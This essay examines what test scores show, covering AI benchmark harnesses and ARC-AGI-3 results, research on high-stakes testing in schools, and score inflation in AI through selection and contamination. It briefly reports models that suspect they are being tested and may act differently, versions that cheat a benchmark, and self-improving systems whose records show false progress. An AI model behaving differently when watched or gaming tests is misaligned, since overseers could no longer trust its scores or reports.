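The results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation. With the standard harness, Astra's score fell from 62.7 per cent at the maximum reasoning setting to 38.6 per cent at the medium one. With the adapter, it scored at least 98 per cent at both settings. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when the reasoning setting was "none". Astra apparently needed long reasoning mainly to recover what it had already worked out.

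The harness accounts for only part of the achievement. The most widely shared comparison, 7.8 per cent for Sol against 99.9 for Astra, mixes the two harnesses, as Constantin notes. But the rise from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, all on the standard harness, is still very large. With memory alone, Sol had also reached only 38.3 per cent on the public games.

A neutral harness gives every company's model the same aids, lets testers read the notes that a model passes to itself, and prevents people from building their own solutions into the software. ARC Prize showed how easily this could happen when it released a harness that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying what humans did. Researchers at Duke University built a fairer one after seeing three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent in a variant of another game, but in yet another game the model scored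 zero with or without it.

This is a strong case against software built for the test, but the adapter is not such software. It uses the same features that OpenAI uses when a customer asks Astra to tidy a spreadsheet. The ARC-AGI-3 paper predicted that the best general ideas from harness research would end up in commercial products, as step-by-step reasoning had. The adapter score is therefore the better guide to what a customer can get from Astra, while the standard score better shows how well a model manages when it can keep only written notes.

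The choice affects rankings as well as totals. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by eleven points with the standard harness and loses by about two with the adapters. The two-point lead is weak evidence that Astra is better, because ARC Prize uses a single run and each of the 55 games is worth 1.8 points, so one or two games could account for it.

### A model or a whole system?

Some of the best contest entries make it hard to maintain the dispute's assumption that a harness either reveals or exaggerates the ability of an underlying model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built around an open model from the Qwen family. Its agents test guesses about a game with short bursts of moves, then store confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files they can consult after the original conversation has gone. The system scored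 75.56 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, running on a single graphics card. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, with no single decisive component.

Without the files, which nobody would call intelligent, the model would lose much of what it had found out. That intelligence depends on several parts is no reason to doubt it. A person with severe amnesia may reason well and still be unable to learn a new job. This supports the proposal by Burnell and colleagues to test the whole system, including whatever serves as its memory.

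Testing the whole system again raises Chollet's question of whether the skill came from the system or its developers. Frieder's agents worked out the rules of each game themselves, and none of the training used the test games. But a person decided in advance that the agents should approach such games by guessing, testing and keeping a list of rejected ideas. That method would help with many other problems, so providing it is fairer than providing a recorded solution. To find out how much of the score came from the method and how much from its fit with ARC-AGI, somebody would have to test the same system, unchanged, on tasks that Frieder never had in mind.

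### From games to work

For Astra, the closest equivalent is to compare its game scores with its results on longer, less tidy tasks. AGI Society lists OpenAI's reported results as 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. In OSWorld 2.0 a model operates a computer, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says Astra spent about 40 minutes on each task. The other two also require extended practical work.

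Astra's scores of 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3 and 41.4 on AutomationBench are not on the same scale. The ARC-AGI-3 score compares Astra with people who had never seen the games. The AutomationBench score does not compare it with ordinary people, many of whom would do badly at professional tasks without training. A machine could fail more than half of those tasks and still be as general as an adult who would fail nearly all of them. Astra's low score is more interesting because Astra does not lack training, and it knows far more about office software than most people who use it for a living.

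Part of the explanation may be that small error rates add up over many steps. If a task has twenty steps and a system gets each one right 95.7 per cent of the time, independently, it will finish only about 41 per cent of tasks without a mistake. A mistake in ARC-AGI-3 is much easier to recover from than, for example, emailing the wrong invoice to a customer, because a wrong move uses up only one action, the player can restart the level, and many games have an undo key.

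Success in the games is also obvious, because the level ends, but in many jobs it is harder to recognise. A manager who asks for "a better summary of the sales figures" may not know what she wants until she sees a few bad ones. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive but expected to see "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks", and expected it to perform best where answers can be checked. The autumn's mathematical discoveries fit that expectation, since a computer can check a proof, but they also show that much difficult work can be checked.

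Broader indexes can separate models that ARC-AGI-3 no longer can. With adapters, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra all score between 99 and 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. On the Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, they score 57, 60 and 62, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Epoch AI's November 2026 assessment, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, rated Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly equal on its own Capabilities Index. But an index is still made of tests, so two models with equal scores may differ greatly in how useful they are to a particular employer.

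*Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) examines how far the component tests can be trusted. Its 29 expert reviewers assessed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only about 16 per cent of the studies used statistical methods to compare models, and around half of the benchmarks aimed to measure something abstract, such as reasoning, without defining it clearly. By comparison, ARC-AGI does well on definitions and human baselines, but less well on statistics because it uses single runs. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in December 2026 that models now often suspect they are being tested, so a score may describe how a model behaves in a test better than how it behaves elsewhere.

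### Has ARC Prize moved the goalposts?

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a system could saturate the benchmark, meaning score too high to leave room for improvement, without proving that it was AGI. It repeated this when Astra saturated the benchmark. Its reason is that the games have a narrow format, predictable behaviour and fixed goals, while the world has none of these. A ten-minute game also cannot test whether a system remembers what it learned months earlier.

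The games come closest to addressing Deutsch's concerns when they leave the player to discover the objective. ARC Prize calls this "goal-setting", but the standard prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. Working out what counts as winning tests the model's understanding, but the model isn't free to choose a different goal, such as turning the maze into a drawing because it finds the game dull.

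ARC Prize had said in advance that passing its benchmark would not prove generality, so it was not moving the goalposts when it announced a harder version after a machine passed. It may look that way to someone who has seen three versions beaten, because a benchmark with "AGI" in its name had stood for years as evidence of what machines lacked. But the logic is sound. If every general system can learn simple games, then a system that cannot learn them is not general, and passing removes only that reason for doubt.

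But with this defence, a sceptic never has to concede, as long as a new test replaces each one that AI passes. No finite set of games could show that a system meets ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which covers every skill a human can acquire. Chollet suggested a stopping point in December 2024, saying that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. The test would then be the whole series of benchmarks rather than any one of them.

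By that standard the record does show a trend. The first version lasted about five years before a model passed 85 per cent, the second no more than fifteen months, and the third less than six months with the adapter. With the standard harness, no model in the table has yet reached 85 per cent on the third version. Designers are finding it harder to make tests that models don't soon pass. They still have ideas for new ones, and the results on longer work suggest where to look for more.

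Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027. It will test for what its designers call the invention gap, the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. This is much closer to what Deutsch means by thinking. But the tasks may be harder to keep within Chollet's rule, because most people rarely invent anything new to everyone. If ten members of the public cannot do the tasks either, a machine's failure will no longer show that it is less general than they are.

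## Does testing harm human learners?

Few adults invent anything new to everyone. Deutsch believes children have always been "cornucopias of creative ideas", and that their elders can train this creativity out of them, as he thinks prehistoric cultures did. When he warns about testing an AGI, he assumes that testing can also harm human learners. He cites no evidence about schools, although psychologists and economists have collected a great deal.

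### Buckets, searchlights and freedom

Deutsch's view of education comes from Popper, who taught in Viennese schools before he became known as a philosopher. Popper attacked what he called the bucket theory of the mind, in which the mind starts out empty and knowledge flows in through the senses. He compared the mind to a searchlight instead, because a learner begins with a question or an expectation and looks for whatever bears on it. Two children who watch a candle go out under a jar may learn different things, because one is wondering where the flame went and the other is wondering whether the glass is hot.

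If pupils learn by pursuing their own questions, an exam mostly shows whether they have studied what the examiner wanted, and revising for it takes time from those questions. Exams would be a sensible measure of learning if pupils simply absorbed what they were taught. In his autobiography, Popper recalled dreaming of a school where nobody had to listen to unwanted answers to questions they had not asked, or study in order to pass exams.

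In the early 1990s Deutsch and the writer Sarah Fitz-Claridge founded Taking Children Seriously, a movement that opposes coercing children, even for their own good. When a parent and child disagree, the movement expects them to look for a solution that both prefer. By this standard a compulsory school test is wrong, but so is a compulsory lesson without a test. The movement should not object to a test that a child chooses, such as when a girl asks a friend to quiz her on French verbs.

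In a 1992 interview for the movement's journal, Deutsch praised video games as a way of learning. A game tests the player's skill every few seconds and usually keeps score, but the player chose to play, can stop when she likes, and only has to try again if she fails. His educational theory therefore gives him a reason to object to compulsion, but not to all testing.

Test scores can help settle whether testing makes people learn less or think less creatively, but not whether compulsion is wrong.

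### Campbell's law

The American psychologist Donald Campbell warned in 1976 that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted by the Fordham Institute). Educators call this Campbell's law. It goes further than Goodhart's law because it predicts that the activity being measured will get worse, as well as the measure. The difference matters for Deutsch's claim because inflated marks mislead parents, but the pupils may still be learning as much as before.

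One of Campbell's examples came from Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, where private contractors taught children who had fallen behind. The contractors' pay depended on how much each child's test score rose, and they taught the children the answers to questions from the final test. When an outside evaluator found out, the contractors replied that everyone had agreed the goal was to raise scores on that test.

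Campbell thought tests could be good indicators of achievement as long as teachers were aiming at general competence, and he did not want to abolish them. The Fordham Institute argues that people who cite his law to oppose testing overlook this. It says he considered measurement essential but wanted safeguards against manipulation.

Test scores can mislead even when everyone is honest. The National Academy of Sciences' *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011) gives the example of a test that covers three quarters of a mathematics course. Suppose teachers take time from the untested quarter, and pupils gain eight points on the tested topics but lose twelve on the others. The test will show a rise of eight points, but pupils will have improved by only three over the whole course (0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 12 = 3). The untested material also tends to require more complex thinking,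 since good questions about it are harder to write.

### Kentucky and Texas

Researchers estimate how much of a rise in scores is real by comparing it with results on a test that nobody has much reason to prepare for. In the United States they generally use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of pupils across the country and doesn't report scores for individual schools or pupils.

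Kentucky introduced a high-stakes test in the early 1990s, designed partly to match NAEP's content. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared results on the two tests in a 1998 study, which the National Academy of Sciences summarises. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-graders' reading scores rose very sharply on the state test but not on NAEP. *Testing Expert Sees ‘Illusions of Progress’ Under NCLB* (Cech, 2008), which reports a talk by Koretz, says their NAEP reading scores fell slightly. Mathematics scores rose on both tests, but only about a quarter as much on NAEP as on the state test, and the NAEP rise was no faster than was typical elsewhere. High-school pupils' large gains on the state test did not appear in their results on the ACT, a college admissions test.

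Kentucky's teachers seem to have known this. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) found that more than half of them thought familiarity with the test had contributed a great deal to the early gains in their own schools. Only 16 per cent said the same of broad improvements in knowledge and skill.

Pupils in Texas had to pass a state test to graduate from high school, and the results also affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so fast in the 1990s that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with those on the national NAEP tests, using standard deviations because the tests had different scales. From 1994 to 1998, fourth-graders' reading scores rose by between 0.31 and 0.49 standard deviations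 on the state test, depending on the ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. A gain of 0.4 would take an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 66th, while a gain of 0.14 would take the same pupil to about the 56th. Pupils in the rest of the country were improving at about the same rate as Texas pupils did on NAEP.

The state test also gave a misleading picture of inequality. By 1998 the gap between black and white pupils' average scores was about half as large on the state test as on NAEP. Over four years it had shrunk substantially on the state test but grown slightly on NAEP. This may be partly because the state test was too easy for some of the best pupils, who already had nearly perfect scores and little room to improve. But Klein and colleagues also cite evidence that teachers in low-scoring schools, where children most needed a good education, spent more time on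 test preparation.

Texas did make real progress in fourth-grade mathematics. Its NAEP scores rose more than the country's, though again less than its scores on the state test.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. Pupils who did well in mathematics on the state test tended to do well on a separate mathematics test, with a correlation of 0.46. But the correlation between the schools' average scores on these two tests was 0.02. A parent comparing these schools by their state results would have learned almost nothing about how well their pupils did on the other test. Twenty schools is a small sample, and a true correlation of up to about 0.45 could have produced this result. Even 0.45 would be low compared with the correlations between the schools' averages on the three other tests, which ranged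 from 0.71 to 0.88. The schools were not typical of Texas, and the researchers were reluctant to generalise from them.

### How much of the gap is inflation?

Such comparisons are weakened by the fact that two reading tests may emphasise different things. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objects that Texas pupils could be expected to improve more on a test that followed the Texas curriculum than on a generic one. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, partly accept this point, saying that comparing trends on two tests is informative only when the difference is very large. Pupils may also make less effort on NAEP because nothing depends on it, but that would lower their scores by about the same amount every year and not hide an improvement.

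A better study design gives pupils a test their district no longer uses. In one large school district, scores fell when officials adopted a new test, then recovered over a few years. Koretz and others gave pupils the old test four years after the district had dropped it. Pupils now did better on the new test than their predecessors had when it was introduced, but worse on the old one. Both tests covered the same subject, so teachers had apparently switched from preparing pupils for the old test's questions to preparing them for the new one's. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, which doubts that high stakes cause inflated scores, calls the evidence "less than abundant" and criticises this study for naming neither the district nor the tests. The criticism is fair, but results from Kentucky and Texas point the same way.

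More recent figures suggest a smaller problem than the one in Texas. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, May 2026) analysed state tests and NAEP from 2009 to 2024, excluding the pandemic, and found that state scores rose faster than NAEP scores by an average of 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Two earlier studies had put the figure at 0.08. Over a decade, a difference of 0.05 every two years would add up to a quarter of a standard deviation, but states often change their tests before then.

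In the new analysis, Reardon and colleagues also found that states with larger gains on their own tests tended to have larger gains on NAEP. They estimate the correlation at between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on how much error the state figures contain. State scores exaggerate progress, but they are still informative. In some cases, the researchers could estimate the true change on NAEP more accurately from a state's own scores, corrected for bias, than from NAEP's smaller sample.

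### What schools did to raise scores

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt looked for signs that teachers in the Chicago public schools had cheated on their pupils' tests. When a teacher changes answer sheets, the class's scores jump and then usually drop the following year, because the children had not learned as much as their scores implied. Many of the sheets may also share an unlikely string of identical answers. From these signs, they estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year, and that its frequency responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

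The Chicago schools later retested some classes under supervision. Classes that the method had identified as suspicious lost more than a year's worth of progress on average, while classes with good teachers kept their gains. The Chicago Reporter, describing an earlier and lower estimate that cheating occurred in about 2 per cent of classrooms, says that cheating accounted for no more than a tenth of the city's gains between 1993 and 1999. It also reports that cheating increased when the city began putting low-scoring schools on probation.

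Teachers could also raise a school's results legally by choosing which children to help. The No Child Left Behind Act, a federal law of 2001, required states to test pupils every year and penalise schools that fell short. A school's rating depended on how many pupils reached a pass mark. Helping a child just below the mark to pass improved the rating, but helping a very weak child who would still fail, or one already far above the mark, did not.

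In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach compared Chicago fifth-graders who took a test after it began to count under the No Child Left Behind Act with similar children who had taken it just before. They made the same comparison for a reform the city introduced in 1996. Both times, children in the middle of the achievement range made noticeable gains in reading and mathematics, while the weakest children made none. The Act gave teachers a reason to neglect some of the children it was meant to help.

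Tests with stakes for pupils can do more direct harm than inflating average scores, because pupils who fail may leave school without a diploma. Twenty-five American states required pupils to pass an exit examination to graduate, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Do High-Stakes Tests Improve Learning?* The National Academy's committee concluded that these examinations reduced the graduation rate by about two percentage points without raising achievement.

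### Real gains under high stakes

*The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011), by Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob, the economist who had studied cheating in Chicago, provides the strongest evidence that high-stakes testing can also improve learning. It used NAEP results rather than scores from high-stakes tests. Some states already had systems similar to the one the federal law required, so the law changed little there. If the law worked, scores should have risen faster, compared with their earlier trends, in the states where such a system was new.

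Dee and Jacob estimated that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by 0.23 standard deviations, with gains among both weak and strong pupils. They found some improvement in eighth-grade mathematics, particularly among low achievers, and no reliable improvement in reading. Coaching for state tests cannot easily explain a gain on NAEP. The result still depends on assuming that the two groups of states would have continued on their earlier trends without the law.

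*Current test-based incentive programs have not consistently raised* (2011), an announcement of the National Academy's review, reports that incentives tied to test scores had not consistently improved achievement. Schemes that rewarded or penalised whole schools, as No Child Left Behind did, produced some of the larger effects. These results are disappointing after decades of effort, but they are not what we would expect if high-stakes testing were generally counterproductive. Primary-school mathematics scores may be easier to raise than reading scores because children learn most of their mathematics at school and teachers can identify the steps they are missing, whereas reading also depends on what children hear and read at home.

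### Quizzes as a way of learning

The tests discussed so far bring rewards or penalties. Psychologists have found that taking a test can improve memory even if nobody marks it. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke asked 120 university students to study short passages about the sun and sea otters. Each student read one passage twice. They read the other once, then wrote down everything they could remember of it, without finding out what they had got wrong.

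Rereading worked better when the final test came after five minutes. Students recalled 81 per cent of the passage they had read twice and 75 per cent of the one they had practised recalling. After a week, practising recall worked better, with 56 per cent recalled compared with 42 per cent for rereading.

In another experiment, 180 students had four sessions with a passage. The table gives the percentage they remembered afterwards.

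| Four sessions | After five minutes | After one week |
|---|---|---|
| Read in all four | 83 | 40 |
| Read in three, recalled in one | 78 | 56 |
| Read in one, recalled in three | 71 | 61 |

Students who only read the passage went through it about fourteen times on average, while those who mainly recalled it read it three or four times. The students who only read were the most confident that they would remember it. Rereading makes a text feel familiar, and people easily mistake this feeling for knowledge. A learner left to her own judgement might therefore choose the worse method. This is some reason to offer her a test, but not to force one on her.

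The benefit also appears in classrooms. Chunliang Yang and colleagues combined 222 studies with more than 48,000 students in *Testing (Quizzing) Boosts Classroom Learning* (2021) and found that quizzes raised later achievement by about half a standard deviation. A 2017 review by Olusola Adesope and colleagues found a benefit of about the same size when the comparison group spent the testing time restudying, so extra time on the material probably doesn't explain the gain. In a later review, Yang and others found that students who had taken practice tests were generally less anxious about the real examination.

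Deutsch could say that remembering facts about sea otters has little to do with thinking. Karpicke and Janell Blunt addressed part of this objection in 2011. They had some students practise recalling a science text while others drew diagrams connecting its ideas, a method teachers recommend for understanding. A week later, those who had practised recall scored about 50 per cent higher on a test that included questions requiring inferences. A review of 122 experiments by Steven Pan and Timothy Rickard (2018) found that the benefits of testing often carry over to new questions, with an average effect of 0.4 standard deviations. It also found that they carry over poorly to material students had read but not been quizzed on.

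Students in these experiments weren't asked to create a new explanation, so the experiments didn't test the ability that matters most to Deutsch. But the results count against a simpler version of his claim. To notice that a theory of the tides is wrong, a person needs to remember many facts about tides, and practice tests help her remember them.

### Rewards, marks and the wish to go on

Deutsch's complaint that outside rewards are "poison" to creative thought has closer parallels in research on motivation. In 1971 the psychologist Edward Deci paid some college students to solve interesting cube puzzles. When they later had free time, they played with the puzzles less than unpaid students did. Two years later, Mark Lepper and others promised some nursery-school children an award for drawing a picture. Back in their classrooms, these children drew less than before. In both experiments, participants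 seem to have started treating something they enjoyed as work.

In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined about a hundred experiments and concluded that rewards do not generally reduce people's interest in a task. They did find a small loss of interest when people expected a reward simply for taking part. Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan replied in 1999 with an analysis of 128 studies. They argued that Cameron and Pierce had averaged interesting tasks with dull ones, in which people had little interest to lose. On interesting tasks, they found that tangible rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on the task by about a third of a standard deviation, while praise increased it by about as much.

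The National Academy of Sciences sided with Deci and his colleagues, but the disagreement is smaller than it looks. In 2001 Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko considered dull and enjoyable tasks separately. They found that rewards can increase interest in dull tasks, but they too found that some rewards reduce interest in activities people already enjoy. A teacher might therefore do some good by rewarding a bored child for practising multiplication, but some harm if she also rewards a keen reader for reading novels.

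Most of these experiments tested the effects of prizes, not examinations. Ruth Butler's 1988 experiment was closer to school life. She gave Israeli children of about eleven two kinds of task, one with right answers and one that called for many different ideas. Some children received comments on their work, some grades, and some both. Comments alone kept the children interested and led to the best later work. Grades generally reduced both interest and performance, although children who were already high achievers mostly stayed interested. Adding comments to the grades did not help, presumably because the children thought mainly about the grades.

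All the children Butler studied had their work assessed, so her results don't show that assessment does harm. Feedback about the work helped them, while a grade mainly showed them where they stood. The National Academy describes other studies with a similar pattern, in which people became less interested after feedback that compared them with others and more interested after feedback on whether they had reached a standard.

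### Creativity under examination

In a 1979 experiment by Teresa Amabile, 95 women at university made paper collages. Some of them expected artists to evaluate their work. Artists then rated all the collages for creativity, without knowing which women had expected evaluation. They generally gave those women's collages lower ratings than the others.

Amabile found one exception. Some of the women who expected evaluation also received specific instructions on how to make a collage that judges would consider creative, and judges rated their collages higher than those of women who expected no evaluation. A supporter of testing could conclude that examiners only need to say clearly what they want. Deutsch could reply that these women were following a recipe, like pupils who skip his imaginary Disobedience lessons to earn the credit. We can't tell from the ratings which interpretation is right,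 because the judges saw only the finished collages.

Later research suggests that the effect depends on what people expect a reward for. In *Rewards and Creative Performance* (2012), Kristin Byron and Shalini Khazanchi combined the results of 60 studies. People produced more creative work when they knew that the reward was for creativity, and slightly less creative work when it was for finishing a task or for performing well in general. This is evidence against the view that every outside reward harms creative thought. But the tasks in such studies, such as thinking of unusual uses for a brick, typically last minutes and fall short of the kind of thinking Einstein did.

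A 1976 experiment by Zur Shapira bears on another of Deutsch's concerns, the freedom to choose a problem. People choosing between puzzles of different difficulty tended to pick fairly easy ones if they would be paid for solving them, and harder ones if they would not. Anyone who wants to be sure of a reward has a good reason to avoid a problem she might not solve. Similarly, a scientist who needs to publish results every year may never begin work that would take ten years.

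### Separating the test from its consequences

In 1987 Wendy Grolnick and Ryan gave three groups of primary-school children the same passage to read. One group expected no test. Another expected questions about what they had learned, with no consequences for their answers. The third expected a grade that their teacher would see. According to the National Academy of Sciences, the children who expected a grade could repeat facts in the short term but understood the ideas significantly less well than both other groups. This suggests that the harm came from the grade rather than from testing itself.

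Pressure on teachers can have the same result, even if the pupils don't know about it. In 1982, Deci and others asked people to teach a puzzle-like task, and told some of them that their students had to perform "up to high standards". These teachers lectured, criticised and gave orders more often than the others. A 1990 study of several primary schools found that the more controlling such teachers became, the worse their pupils did on objective tests. This is the clearest example of testing being counterproductive in Deutsch's sense, since the pressure to raise results lowered them.

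A narrow target does a different kind of harm. The Texas questions changed every year but closely resembled the previous year's, so teachers could raise scores by drilling pupils on particular types of question. Pass marks encouraged Chicago's schools to neglect their weakest children. Using average scores would have encouraged this less, because every child's improvement would have counted. Klein and colleagues recommend using separate tests for decisions about pupils and about schools, and checking any gains against a test that carries no rewards. They say they are not against testing.

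High stakes often come with outside control, but not always. A woman learning to fly has a lot at stake in her licence test, and may still study willingly because she has always wanted to be a pilot. The National Academy cites several studies in which students who accepted a goal as their own, even one they did not find interesting in itself, understood more and were happier than those who felt controlled. The harm from pressure seems to depend less on how large the consequences are than on whether the learner has accepted the goal as her own.

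This evidence partly supports Deutsch on the moral question. Pupils do not choose to take an exit examination, and some of them lose a diploma because of it. A defender of compulsory schooling would answer that children who learn too little also lose much of their freedom as adults. The experiments cannot settle this disagreement, but they give schools a reason to prefer comments and ungraded quizzes, which achieve much of what teachers want from tests with less coercion.

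The experiments are also short, whereas Deutsch worries that years of training leave an adult unable to imagine doing otherwise. Nobody has randomly assigned children to grow up with or without tests and then compared how many discoveries they made. A small loss of curiosity in an hour-long experiment might disappear by the next day or might accumulate over twelve years of school.

"Any testing" is therefore too broad a description of what harms human learners. Roediger and Karpicke's students took tests and remembered more, and Butler's pupils received judgements of their work and stayed interested. But Deutsch wrote only that any testing *risks* being counterproductive, and a harmless test can easily become a harmful one. For example, a weekly quiz helps pupils remember what they have read. If the head teacher starts using the scores to decide which teachers to promote, the teachers will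 have a reason to teach to the quiz, even if the questions stay the same.

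## Does testing during development distort AI systems?

When an AI developer trains many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score, that version's lead is probably partly luck, even if nobody prepared it for the test. A head teacher who promotes whichever teacher's pupils did best on a quiz faces the same problem.

### Choosing the best of a hundred

Suppose each version's score is the sum of its ability and an error, such as luck in which questions came up. Assume that abilities and errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The scores then have a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest score among 100 versions will on average be about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.55. Ability accounts for half of the variance in scores, so the winner's ability will on average be half of its score,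 or about 1.77. The developer should therefore expect the winner's score to overstate its ability, but choosing it is still better than picking a version at random, which would have an expected ability of 0.

Now suppose she prepares the versions for the test, and the preparation raises some scores much more than others without changing anyone's ability. If the variance of the error rises to 4, the winner will score about 5.6. But ability now accounts for only a fifth of the variance in scores, so the winner's expected ability falls to about 1.1. The developer gets a higher score but a worse model, about as good as the one she could have expected from trying only ten versions without preparation.

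Under these assumptions, trying more versions always raises the winner's expected ability, but by less and less. This no longer holds if a few versions can cheat. Suppose one version in a thousand has a trick that earns a perfect score whatever its ability, while the rest are as in the first example.

| Versions tried | Chance that none can cheat | Winner's expected ability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.08 |
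| 100 | 90% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | about 0 |

With 10,000 versions, the developer would see a perfect score but might as well have picked a version at random. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) summarises research that found a similar pattern when a program generates many answers and keeps the one that a grader scores highest. As the number of answers grows, the chosen answer's score keeps rising, while its true quality rises and then falls.

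*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies this kind of arithmetic to AI systems that improve themselves by testing proposed changes and keeping the best. Suppose a change makes the system one point worse, and the test's error has a standard deviation of one point. The change will look like an improvement about 16 per cent of the time. In those cases the test overrates the change by 1.53 points on average, so it appears to gain about half a point when it actually loses one. If most proposed changes are harmful, such a system could keep getting worse while its records show steady progress.

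Luck usually adds only a little to the top score on real leaderboards. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks on which 173 models had scores. They drew 5,000 random samples of the tasks, ranked the models again on each sample, and measured how far each winner's score exceeded the same model's score on all the tasks. They estimated that the leading score of 79.2 per cent was about 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess in the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

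Errors of this size can decide which company announces a record, but they can't explain years of rising scores. They come from having a limited number of questions, so keeping the questions secret does not remove the errors. Halving the errors takes about four times as many questions.

### Ten years with the same test

For about a decade, researchers used the same ImageNet photographs to choose between methods of image recognition. If this had fitted their models to those particular photographs, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy on new photographs, because the most tuning had gone into them.

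Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by collecting 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period. They paid people to check the labels using the original instructions. Every model did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking hardly changed. The accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 model that set off the boom in deep learning, fell from 56.5 to 44.0 per cent, but it ranked 64th on both sets. The 2018 model that ranked first on the old photographs fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent and ranked third on the new ones.

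The newer model therefore lost slightly less than the old one. In general, each point gained on the old photographs corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that reusing the test probably had not caused the drop. They thought the new photographs were slightly harder, and scores returned almost exactly to their original level when they used only the easiest of the photographs they had collected.

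This result counts against the strongest claims of distortion. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that once people optimise for a benchmark, its score "increasingly measures the optimization process itself". This had not happened to ImageNet after ten years of optimisation. Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

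However, a loss of 11 points on photographs of the same kind, from the same website, is large, equal by one measure to about five years of progress. ImageNet was a good guide to which model was better, but a poor guide to how well any of them would do with slightly different pictures. A hospital deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know how often it will be wrong, as well as how it compares with other models.

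Reusing the test may have done little harm because researchers who see only an overall score learn very little about individual photographs. Language models can have much closer contact with a test because the web pages they are trained on may include its questions and answers.

### Answers in the training data

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of contamination in GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems of the same type without help from AI. In one, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to know what price would give him a $24 profit. People could hardly tell the old problems from the new ones, and solved slightly more of the new ones in fifteen minutes, so the new set was not harder.

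The worst-affected models scored about 8 per cent lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of the old problems tended to drop further, which suggests they had partly memorised those problems. But the leading models of the time dropped very little. Contamination had inflated the scores of the models that had memorised most, but even they could solve new problems. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, lost 6 per cent but still solved more than half of them.

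The problem became more serious for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark OpenAI created in 2024 by checking and filtering an older one. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tasks as one of two reasons. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Some could be passed only by using a function name that the instructions never mentioned. Others checked for features that nobody had requested. Those 82 tasks make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark, so even an excellent programmer would struggle to score much above 84 per cent honestly.

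The other reason was contamination. OpenAI examined models from three companies, including its own, and all of them could reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of these required a setting that the instructions did not mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from a later version of the software.

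OpenAI says the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress at first. As models approached the highest score honestly possible, further gains depended more on what they had seen in training. An unchanged test can therefore be a good guide for years and then become a bad one.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July after concluding that almost 30 per cent of its tests were broken (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail that includes checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

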